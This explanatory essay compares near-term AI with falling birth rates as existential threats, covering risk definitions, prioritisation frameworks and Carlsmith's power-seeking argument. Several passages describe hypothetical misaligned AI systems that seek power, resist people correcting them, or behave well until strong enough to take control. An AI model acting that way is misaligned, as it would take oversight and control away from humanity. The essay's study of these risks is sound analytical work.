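# Near-term AI as an existential threat, compared with population decline and other slow risks

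## What it means to call a threat existential, and what is being compared

Philosophers and risk researchers use "existential threat" to mean a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. For much of the twentieth century, the leading example was nuclear war. Two newer candidates are advanced artificial intelligence and falling birth rates. People may build AI systems more capable than themselves within decades and then lose control of them. Birth rates in countries holding most of the world's people are now too low to keep a population steady, which could shrink humanity generation after generation.

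Opinions differ sharply on whether population decline is an existential threat. In June 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that low birth rates were "a bigger risk than AI, so I'd put it at #1", and that humanity would cease to exist if the trends continued, as Republic World reported in *Elon Musk ranks low birth rate first among his biggest worries* (2022). The same year, the blogger Scott Alexander called the claim that underpopulation could cause human extinction "100% false" in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, on Astral Codex Ten. He thought the population would not fall below today's level for centuries, and that AI would probably change everything first.

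Musk has since repeated both warnings. Fortune (2022) reported that in August 2022 he called population collapse a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. In September 2026 he wrote that "humanity is dying out", according to OK! Magazine's *Humanity Is Dying Out* (2026), and a month later, about Italy and Japan, that "entire countries and cultures will go extinct forever", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Declining Birth Rates Could Threaten Entire Civilisations* (2026). On AI, he told a conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that the chance of it going bad could be 10% to 20%, Fortune (2024) reported. IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* (2026) reports that he gave The Economist the same range in July 2026 and added that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. That December he told Tablet magazine that a natural disaster, a world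 war or a runaway superintelligence could always destroy humanity. The list does not include birth rates in the version published by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in *Маск* (2026). In August 2025 he predicted that AI would raise the birth rate, though Futurism noted that he did not explain why. He did not rank AI and birth rates against each other again in any of these later remarks.

Musk's 2022 tweet is still the plainest ranking he has given, but it doesn't specify what "bigger" means. Experts CNN consulted about his global-warming comparison said such problems are difficult to compare, according to a National Library of Medicine summary, *Elon Musk thinks the population will collapse* (2022). Some of that difficulty comes from loose wording, which can be fixed.

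### Extinction, catastrophe and risk factors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it. A terminal one kills its victims or permanently harms them so badly that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, so none of them is an existential risk.

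Bostrom reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where an existential risk threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Greaves explains the word "premature" in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so an end that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020) he distinguishes extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape.

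Under Bostrom's wording, human extinction might not count as existential if intelligent machines outlived us, because they would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth. To compare AI with falling birth rates, we need a definition that counts the loss of humans regardless of what survives them. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

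Suppose a pandemic kills half of humanity. Some four billion people die, which is worse than anything on record, and some four billion survive, about as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. If the survivors rebuild, the disaster is global but endurable. Such a danger is usually called a global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Some critics find this classification callous. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that it places violence on a planetary scale in a less risky category and leaves out genocide because genocide strikes one people and not the species. The objection is fair against anyone who treats Bostrom's categories as a ranking of evils, but they concern only whether humanity as a whole can recover. The same distinction applies to Musk's remark about Italy and Japan. The death of a culture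 is a terminal but local loss, and population decline would be existential only if it were worldwide and humanity never recovered.

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* names permanent global totalitarianism beside extinction as an example, though everybody may survive such a regime, and their descendants may too. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that by "terminal" Bostrom does not mean the end of the human line. The catastrophe has to be permanent, so a world dictatorship that collapsed after two hundred dreadful years would not count, because humanity would still have its future. Permanent catastrophes that people survive matter more for AI than for birth rates, because one of the outcomes that AI researchers fear is disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people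 survive.

A world population that settles at 100 million is harder to classify. This could happen without anyone dying early. If the population never recovers and potential is measured by the number of lives, such a world loses 99% of what a steady ten billion would have had over the same period, which is surely "most". If potential means what humanity could learn, build and become, 100 million people might still achieve much of it, but more slowly. And if later generations could choose to grow again, the loss is not permanent and the case falls outside the definition on either measure. To call population decline existential, one must therefore also claim that it would not reverse and that a small humanity would be badly diminished.

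A more modest worry, which needs neither claim, is that falling births could be an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely but need not cause one itself. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, which cites Ord, pairs it with the security factor, which makes a catastrophe less likely. For example, a world of 100 million people might have too few engineers to deflect an asteroid. The small population would then be a risk factor for the catastrophe caused by the asteroid.

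### The ideas behind the comparison

Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-run future, and which of them matter most. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, for example, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Ord's plan, as summarised in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book, is for humanity to bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there, and only then spend a long period working out what kind of future would be best. On this view, a severe but temporary recession may matter less than a small, lasting change in how carefully a few laboratories work. The order of events also matters, because a technology that arrives in time can make a slower problem irrelevant, as Alexander expects AI to do.

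Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that future people count as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect how well they live or whether they live at all. One can fear existential catastrophe without being a longtermist. Ord also appeals to the harm that a catastrophe would do to people now living, and to a debt we may owe to the generations that built what we have. The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that moral theories agree on this as widely as Ord suggests. Some philosophers hold that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. On their view, a peaceful extinction might be no loss, and might even be welcome. This objection weakens the case for worrying about birth rates more than the case for worrying about AI, because a decline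 in which people have fewer children is about as peaceful as an extinction could be.

The demographic side of the comparison rests on two numbers, the total fertility rate and replacement fertility. The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates. Worldwide it fell from about five in 1950 to 2.3 in 2021, according to United Nations figures in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims Prosperity—Not Poverty—Collapses Birth Rates* (2026). The UN accepts that the fall is large but has disputed the word "collapse". News stories often give births per thousand inhabitants instead, which also depends on how old the population is. Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation replaces itself. It is about 2.1 rather than two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. In 2023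 over 71% of the world's people lived in countries at or below that level, up from 45% a decade earlier, according to OK! Magazine's report on US Census Bureau findings.

Transformative AI means AI that can do most human work, including research, and so changes the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. The term applies whether the change is good or bad. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. A chatbot that flatters its users against its makers' wishes is misaligned, but nobody considers that an existential threat by itself. The existential worry is about a system that is both transformative and misaligned. The Notre Dame reviewer summarises Ord's concern as a system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect and whose goals do not coincide with our flourishing. Catastrophe is also possible without misalignment, because a small group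 could use a perfectly obedient system to set up the permanent dictatorship described above.

### Four things that "AI is the greater threat" can mean

Someone who says that AI is a greater threat than population decline may be making any of four claims:

1. AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.
2. AI would cause one earlier.
3. An AI catastrophe would destroy more.
4. An extra unit of effort, say a million dollars or a year of a researcher's time, does more good if it goes to AI.

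People often treat these claims as the same, but it is easy to accept one and reject the other. Musk's remarks make the most sense if he accepts the second and rejects the first. He gives AI a 10% to 20% chance of going badly and expects it to take charge within ten years. He describes extinction through low birth rates as what will happen if current trends merely continue. He has never set out the argument this way, so this is only one reading, but it would let him consistently believe both that AI could wipe us out soon and that birth rates are the bigger risk.

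The third claim can be false even when the first two are true. An economist might expect AI systems to take control within twenty years and leave people alive, comfortable and powerless. She could think this more likely and closer than extinction through slow population decline, yet still consider that extinction worse. If both threats end in extinction, they are closer to equally bad, since nearly all of the far future is lost either way. They would still differ in that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone alive at the time, whereas a decline through low fertility kills nobody.

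A little algebra helps with the fourth claim. Let *p* be the probability that a threat causes an existential catastrophe and *L* the loss if it does. The expected loss is *p* × *L*. One more unit of effort reduces that loss by Δ*p* × *L*, where Δ*p* is the amount by which the effort lowers the probability. The second expression does not include *p*, though *p* limits how large Δ*p* can be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two losses are equal and that a million dollars would lower the risk from AI from 10% to 9.999%, or the risk from population decline from 1% to 0.99%. Although AI is then ten times as dangerous, the money does ten times as much good when spent on population decline.

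The reverse is just as coherent. A demographer could be convinced that humanity will eventually dwindle away unless something changes, think an AI catastrophe much less likely, and still give her money to AI safety. Her reason would be that her grandchildren will have their own chance to deal with birth rates, while an AI catastrophe in the 2030s would leave no second chance.

### Years on one side, generations on the other

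"Near-term", applied to AI, covers anything from a few years to a few decades. That range includes Musk's ten years and the three decades in an estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. IBTimes UK reports that Hinton sees a roughly 10% chance of AI contributing to human extinction in that period.

Population decline is slower because it happens through births, and a generation takes about thirty years to have its children. Italy's fertility rate was 1.14 in 2025, about 54% of the replacement rate of 2.1. If that rate held, the next three generations would be about 54%, 29% and 16% of the size of the original. This is the 84% drop, over about ninety years, in the post on X that prompted Musk's remark about vanishing countries. The figure is hypothetical, as IBTimes UK says, because it assumes a constant fertility rate and leaves out migration, which kept Italy's actual population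 roughly stable in 2025.

Total population also lags behind births, because large generations born earlier are still alive and still having children. Demographers call this population momentum. It is one reason the Census Bureau expects the world to grow from 8.1 billion people in 2025 to 10.2 billion in 2060, even with fertility so low in many places. If every country had Italy's fertility rate from now on, it would take about seven generations, or a little over two centuries, for generations to shrink to a size that fits a world of 100 million. Ord's estimates of existential risk cover the next hundred years, and over that period such a decline would hardly count as a route to extinction, even if nothing ever stopped it.

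## How existential risks are ranked

To compare threats by what extra effort can achieve, a donor needs to know Δ*p*, how much a given sum would lower the probability of each catastrophe. Hardly anyone can guess this directly, so people who set priorities usually split it into three easier estimates. Importance is how much a problem matters, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets now. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and a mathematical form of it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

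### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Cotton-Barratt chose definitions whose units cancel:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra dollars

The good done per extra dollar is the product of a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. An extra $1 million raises the budget of a $10 million field by 10% and that of a $10 billion field by 0.01%. If both problems mattered equally, and the same percentage increase achieved as much in each, the million would do about a thousand times as much good in the smaller field.

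The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming, according to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Because problems can differ this much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. No single factor determines a problem's rank. Ageing, for example, accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes study its physical causes, but many scientists think it would be extremely hard to stop.

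The ranking also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria will look more pressing than "global health" because it is an unusually promising part of global health. An advocate could skew a comparison between AI and birth rates in the same way, by setting one cheap and promising fertility treatment against the whole of AI safety. Indirect effort also complicates the ranking. Governments that subsidise childcare may raise birth rates without meaning to, and companies that want obedient products do some AI safety work for commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours doesn't count such effort when scoring neglectedness, but lowers the tractability score because other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

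Dividing by current effort makes sense only if returns diminish. If every extra worker achieved as much as the last, it wouldn't matter how many others were already working on the problem. MacAskill and colleagues suggest "leverage" as an alternative to neglectedness, which is the progress that one more unit of work makes now, divided by the average progress per unit over the whole job. Under constant returns, leverage stays at one however many people work on the problem.

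There is a decent argument that returns to spending diminish when nobody knows how hard a problem is, and it also shows roughly how fast. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives nuclear fusion and machine superintelligence as examples of such problems. Suppose a problem is solved once total spending passes a threshold somewhere between $10 million and $100 billion. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, every doubling of spending has the same chance of success. Going from $10 million to $20 million is as promising as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, though the second step costs a thousand times more. Expected progress then grows with the logarithm of spending, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Cotton-Barratt has extended the analysis from single problems to whole research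 fields.

The argument fails for projects whose cost people can estimate well, such as giving every child a laptop. Paying parents to have children might be more like supplying laptops than developing fusion, if a government knew how many births each payment added.

### Importance as a share of total risk

In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Ord simplifies the first factor, importance, by treating it as the amount a risk contributes to total existential risk. He reasons that all existential catastrophes destroy most of humanity's potential, so the losses are similar and a risk's importance depends mainly on its probability.

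A risk's contribution is the amount by which eliminating it would lower the total risk, which can differ from its probability. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks this century, one of 50% and one of 10%. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, so the total risk is 55%. Eliminating the larger risk would lower the total to 10%, a drop of 45 percentage points. Eliminating the smaller would lower it to 50%, a drop of five points. The larger risk is therefore nine times as important, although it is only five times as probable. If the smaller risk could strike only in futures that the larger would have ruined anyway, eliminating it would not lower the total risk at all. This effect especially reduces the importance of slow threats such as population decline, because a recovery in birth rates cannot help if AI has already caused a catastrophe.

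The assumption of similar losses is weaker for population decline than for AI, since a small humanity might keep much of its potential. Ord considered a case like this in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Arden Koehler suggested that humanity might be less likely to settle space if Earth could support only a billion people. Ord doubted that the effect would be large, but accepted that losing half of humanity's potential would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe. So a 10% chance of losing half would count the same as a 5% chance of losing everything.

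Ord argues that the ideal global portfolio gives each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk, provided that the risks are equally tractable or we have no idea which are more tractable. He calls this the principle of proportionality. A single donor should give wherever her money moves the world's actual spending towards that portfolio, which may mean giving everything to one cause rather than dividing her money in the same proportions.

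An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Assume logarithmic returns, so that

risk removed = *k* × *P* × ln(1 + extra effort ÷ current effort)

where *P* is the probability of the catastrophe, *k* measures tractability and ln is the natural logarithm. Someone has $10 million to give.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (*P*) | 5% | 1% |
| Tractability (*k*) | 0.1 | 0.02 |
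| Current effort | $1 billion | $20 million |
| ln(1 + extra ÷ current) | 0.00995 | 0.405 |
| Risk removed by an extra $10 million | 5.0 in 100,000 | 8.1 in 100,000 |

Risk B is a fifth as likely as risk A and a fifth as tractable, yet money spent on B does about 60% more good. Doubling the effort would remove 7% of risk A and 1.4% of risk B, but it would cost $1 billion for A and $20 million for B. This fiftyfold difference in cost outweighs B's combined twenty-fivefold disadvantage in likelihood and tractability.

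In the Global Priorities Project's model, a *k* of 0.1 roughly corresponds to a problem that might cost anywhere from the amount already spent to about 22,000 times that much to solve. A *k* of 0.02 roughly corresponds to one with the same range of possible costs but only a one-in-five chance of being solvable.

B's advantage also disappears as it receives more money. Under this formula, the next dollar reduces a risk by *k* × *P* ÷ current effort, and the best division of money makes that figure equal for every risk. Effort should therefore be proportional to *k* × *P*, which is twenty-five times as large for A as for B. Once B had received another $20 million, for a total of $40 million, further money would do equal good in either place. If *k* were the same for both, Ord's principle would hold, and the ideal ratio would be five to one, the ratio of their probabilities.

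All this assumes that returns to spending are logarithmic. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* notes that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grants this way by default but models those of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a curve that flattens more slowly. On the slower curve, doubling the spending cuts the value of the next dollar by about 23% instead of half, and having a fiftieth of the money gives a field an advantage of only about four to one. If A kept its fivefold leads in *P* and *k*, it would then win comfortably. The case for funding a cause because it is neglected therefore depends partly on how quickly returns diminish, which few people have measured.

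### How much can tractability vary?

Critics of Ord's chapter have objected that he spends much of the book estimating probabilities and almost none of it estimating tractability, though he agrees that priorities depend on both. This is a real gap. The critics cite engineered pandemics, where the science is fairly well understood and much of the remaining work is engineering, regulation and policy. With AI, experts disagree even about how a catastrophe would unfold. This might be a reason to expect less from each dollar spent on AI, in which case it would be unfair to say that we have "no idea which is more tractable". The critics also object that Ord credits the principle of proportionality to Cotton-Barratt, whose original article offered it as a conjecture without proof. This matters less, because the principle follows from logarithmic returns in a few lines, as shown above.

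Ord suggests in an endnote that changing the odds of an event by a fixed factor may take about the same resources whatever its starting probability. Halving the odds takes a 50% risk down to 33%, a 1% risk to about 0.5% and a 99% risk to about 98%. If he is right, a given effort lowers the probability most for risks in the middle of the range, and somebody who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely or nearly certain should expect efforts to prevent it to lower its probability only slightly.

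Another reply is that tractability probably varies less than importance. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of Amy, who thinks one cause is 300 times larger in scale than another, and Bernard, who answers that it may be 100 times less tractable. The post argues that differences in scale that large are common, but that a 100-fold difference in tractability is a very strong claim. Bernard must believe that the smaller cause is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger one.

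Assuming that risks are equally tractable helps to rank them when their probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, as those of AI and asteroids may. It helps much less when the probabilities differ by a factor of ten, because a plausible difference in tractability could reverse the order. Evidence about tractability would be a better basis for comparing AI with falling birth rates, and some exists because governments have been trying to raise birth rates for decades.

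### Soon, sudden, sharp

Two risks with the same probability may differ in urgency. Ord gives priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp, meaning that they strike early, unfold fast and are unlikely to come after smaller disasters that could serve as warnings.

He puts the soonest risks first for several reasons. They have to be dealt with before they strike, while later risks can wait. Later risks will also probably attract more resources as humanity grows more powerful and more people come to understand its situation, so they are less neglected than they look today. Finally, it is easier to see what will help against a danger that is close, and work on a remote one is more likely to be misdirected.

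Suddenness matters because a slow disaster gives the public and policymakers time to react, which a fast-spreading pandemic may not. Sharpness matters because people can't learn from a disaster if its first occurrence is also its last. Floods are less sharp, since a country that loses thousands of people to one may build defences before another that would kill millions.

An AI takeover would be sudden if a system went from roughly human ability to control of the world within weeks. It could easily be sharp too, if a misaligned system behaved well until it was strong enough to win, though a more gradual rise in ability would probably bring smaller failures first. Whether it counts as soon depends on forecasts of when such systems will exist. Extinction through depopulation, a fall in world population that continues generation after generation, would not be soon, sudden or sharp. It is centuries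 away even at Italy's current birth rate, it would proceed one generation at a time, and villages would empty and schools would close long before the end. Soonness is measured by the date of the catastrophe, so depopulation does not count as soon even though birth rates are already low.

One of Ord's reasons is that he expects later generations to have more resources for dealing with later risks, but a shrinking population might leave them with fewer.

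Cotton-Barratt tried to put numbers on the value of soonness. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for a world where roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years with work for a world where it arrives in the fifty years after that. His first model multiplies three ratios:

1. The probability of the early scenario, divided by the probability of the late one.
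2. How relevant today's work would prove in the early scenario, compared with the late one.
3. The total resources that people will devote to the late scenario before the deadline, divided by the total for the early one.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates whose medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. An early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely to them, but extra work on it was worth about three times as much, mainly because few other people would have time to contribute.

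Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later. This favours the late scenario, because early recruits have longer to bring in others. With the median estimates, work on the late scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. In the full version of the first model, the two scenarios can be any two existential risks, so one could ask the same questions about AI and depopulation. Even given a strong preference for working on risks that could come soon, a late risk could still rank first if it were probable enough.

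### Counting risk factors

Population decline may matter most as a risk factor for other catastrophes. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared for the coming century and nothing else changed.

Ord uses war between great powers as an example. He guessed that a guarantee against such wars would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, since governments would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He estimates the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. Unlike a great-power war, an asteroid could destroy humanity by itself, but Ord puts that risk at far below 1%. By this method, a diplomat who eases tensions between China and the United States may be doing more for humanity's survival than an astronomer who tracks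 asteroids.

The shares of risk attributed to different factors need not add up to the total. Suppose a catastrophe worth three points of risk could happen only if a great-power war coincided with a breakdown in the world's food supply. Preventing either one would remove all three points, so each factor counts for three, but preventing both would still remove only three. The shares in a list of risk factors can therefore sum to far more than 100% of the danger.

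Applied to birth rates, the method compares the risk in the world we expect with the risk in one where fertility stays at replacement level and everything else is as similar as possible. The result depends on the period. Population momentum would keep the two worlds much alike for some decades, so the difference in risk may be small over this century even if it is large over the next three. Low fertility could also reduce risk, making it a security factor, if a larger population would invent dangerous technologies sooner.

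Ord called his own idea "a dangerous observation" because almost any worthy cause, including better education, can claim to reduce existential risk by some route. He feared that people would use this to justify generic work on issues that everyone already thinks important, and neglect specific dangers where a little effort could achieve much more. A very large risk factor can also be a poor target, because so many things affect it that one person's contribution is negligible. Promoting cheaper housing to raise birth rates, and thereby reduce existential risk, has both problems. Cheaper housing already has millions of supporters, and its effect on existential risk depends on at least two uncertain steps.

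### Choosing a criterion to suit the conclusion

Existential risks can be ranked by probability, tractability, neglectedness, three marks of urgency and the indirect effects of risk factors. Critics of Ord's chapter object that he doesn't explain how to combine these criteria. They imagine one person who puts AI first because it is the most probable risk and a sharp one, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. Both use reasonable criteria, and the chapter doesn't show who is right. A nuclear-industry lobbyist could choose the criterion that makes nuclear risks look small, and honest people may do the same without noticing.

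People can rank existential risks by criteria that favour the risk they already care about. Someone worried about falling birth rates can stress that the decline is under way and weakens defences against every other risk, while someone worried about AI can stress that it could cause a catastrophe quickly and without warning.

The complaint is a fair objection to using the criteria as a checklist, but most of the criteria aren't independent. Few people will have time to work on a risk that is coming soon, so soonness affects neglectedness. Suddenness and sharpness also affect neglectedness, because they reduce how much work people will do in response to events. A risk factor's indirect effects are part of its importance. Once the estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness include these effects, the criteria don't need separate weights, and adding points for urgency would count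 it twice.

Bias can still enter this method through the estimates. The answers that Cotton-Barratt collected for his first model ranged from 0.17 to 1.7 for the first ratio, from 0.5 to 3 for the second and from 1.4 to 30 for the third. Using the lowest answers makes work on early AI about an eighth as valuable as work on late AI, while using the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. He admitted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion, but critics can at least see which ratio they disagree with.

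### Vulnerability, interaction and whose values

A deeper criticism is that threats should not be ranked singly. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out that specialists in disasters and climate change divide risk into four parts. In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, exposure is the number of people living nearby, vulnerability is the weakness of their buildings, and response risk is the harm that a badly chosen reaction might do. Cremer and Kemp argue that most writing on existential risk deals only with hazards and takes them one at a time.

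Listing hazards separately can hide serious dangers. One of their examples is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which looks like no great threat by itself. But if a war or a solar storm disabled the system for long enough, the warming it had masked would return very fast. A list of separate hazards has no obvious place for this combination, or for depopulation. A smaller population does most of its damage, if it does any, by leaving society more vulnerable to other hazards, because there are fewer people to design a vaccine or rebuild a power grid. A researcher who looks only for things that kill everyone will score depopulation near zero before examining the evidence.

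Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a given process, in a given state of the world, raises the overall chance of extinction, rather than whether it is an existential risk. Ord's imaginary button comes close to this, since removing a factor also removes its effects in combination with others. But Cremer and Kemp doubt his division between direct risks and risk factors because they think nobody understands society well enough to draw it. They note that forecasters struggle to predict economic output a year ahead and get population growth wrong despite knowing all the essential variables. This warning is fair, but it applies at least as much to their own question, because a model with four kinds of risk and the links between them needs more guesses than a list of hazards. They accept that such a model would be harder to build.

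They also suspect that speculation leads people to rank AI higher. Data limit what climate scientists can claim, but nobody can yet rule out a story about a system that doesn't exist. Ord gave a partial answer when Wiblin and colleagues asked him about climate change. People had nuclear weapons from 1945, and it was reasonable to fear that a nuclear war might end humanity even though scientists did not think of nuclear winter until the early 1980s. An unprecedented change can therefore deserve concern before anyone has worked out the mechanism. This argument doesn't establish how much concern is justified, and it supports some concern about unprecedented depopulation as well as about AI.

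Cremer and Kemp also object to the values behind the influential definitions of existential risk. They say these definitions come from a small group that combines three uncommon beliefs: that the best future contains as much wellbeing as possible, that technologically enhanced successors could have more valuable lives than ours, and that shaping the far future is an overwhelming duty. In one of Bostrom's typologies, it is an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity. By that standard, a billion years of peace and fairness without major new inventions would be as much a failure as dying in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the first belief.

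Value judgments affect the ranking of population decline more than the ranking of AI. Nearly everyone would regard machines killing all humans as a catastrophe, but people would disagree far more about whether a stable and contented world of 100 million people would be one. Anyone who ranks depopulation near AI, or dismisses it, has probably taken a side in that disagreement.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of what could cause extinction from the ethics of whether extinction or stagnation would be bad, and to state their moral assumptions openly. They would also put proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens, partly because they think diverse groups judge better and partly to restrain extreme measures. They concede that the separation can't be complete, and that almost everyone can agree in advance that certain outcomes, such as nuclear winter, are bad. So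 the objection doesn't rule out ranking risks. A government that funds AI safety, family policy and pandemic defence from one budget ranks them whenever it divides the money, whether or not it publishes its reasons.

The brake seems the more persuasive part of the proposal. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they were slow to give back, and Cremer and Kemp fear that a threat of extinction would be the strongest excuse for doing so. They are concerned about mass surveillance meant to stop dangerous technologies. A state that declared low birth rates an existential threat might restrict contraception on the same grounds. The harm would begin at once, centuries before anyone could check whether the threat had been real.

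## The argument that AI could soon cause an existential catastrophe

People who rank AI first among existential risks usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI systems that outperform people at most strategically important work, such as research, engineering, persuasion and military planning, may exist within years or decades.
2. Some of these systems will be misaligned, or people will misuse them.
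3. Such systems could gain lasting power over humanity.
4. People would not prevent this in time.
5. The loss would be permanent.

A sceptic needs to defeat only one of the five premises, while a believer has to defend them all.

The best-known defence of this argument is Carlsmith's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers systems that make and carry out plans, accurately represent what they would gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world. His main idea is that such a system has a reason to seek power whatever its objective, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with nearly everything. An AI accident could therefore be harder to contain than an industrial accident such as a radioactive leak, because a misaligned system might try to stop people from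 correcting it.

Carlsmith's argument covers the period to 2070 and deals only with misalignment, so the second premise above, which includes misuse, is broader than his.

A shorter version comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. It has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then look for ways in which humanity could survive, and find four main "survival stories":

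- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. Premise 1 fails.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful. Premise 4 fails.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. Premise 2 fails, at least for misalignment.
- Oversight: powerful and misaligned systems exist, but people can reliably detect and disable them. Premise 3 or 4 fails.

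Cappelen and his co-authors think this puts the burden of proof on optimists, who must explain which story of survival they believe. That seems too quick, since someone can be confident of getting home tonight without knowing which train she will catch. But the exercise is useful because people who call every story of destruction speculative can easily forget that the stories of survival are speculative too.

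Their time frame is a few thousand years, and they count humanity as not surviving if its population is drastically reduced for that long. Low birth rates could conceivably cause such a reduction over the same period. So their argument may show that AI is an existential risk, but not that the danger is close, which depends mostly on the first premise.

### How capable, and how soon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has produced some of the best evidence for premise 1. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a given model can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks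 could not reliably measure anything longer. The figure rose more than 250-fold in about three years, but completing tidy, easily scored tasks half the time is much easier than running a company or a war.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that once AI systems are roughly as intelligent as people, their makers can use them to improve AI further, and each improvement could speed up the next. Researchers are already working towards this. Sceptics answer that more computing power won't teach a language model to plan, and that developers may run short of human data to train on. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia, so the timing remains uncertain.

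Some objections to premise 1 have quickly become outdated. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued that language models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023, and pointed to the modest gains of GPT-4.5. By METR's measure, progress was speeding up. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled about every seven months overall since 2019, but every three or four months since 2024.

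In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad makes a more durable objection. He disputes that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and if it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite in a year and a half. Thorstad thinks claims like this need far stronger evidence than anyone has offered, because fast growth often levels off. One of his examples is world population, which a famous model from 1960 implied would become infinite by 2026.

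He also expects ideas for improving AI to become harder to find. In most fields, researchers make the easiest discoveries first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put in far more money and labour.

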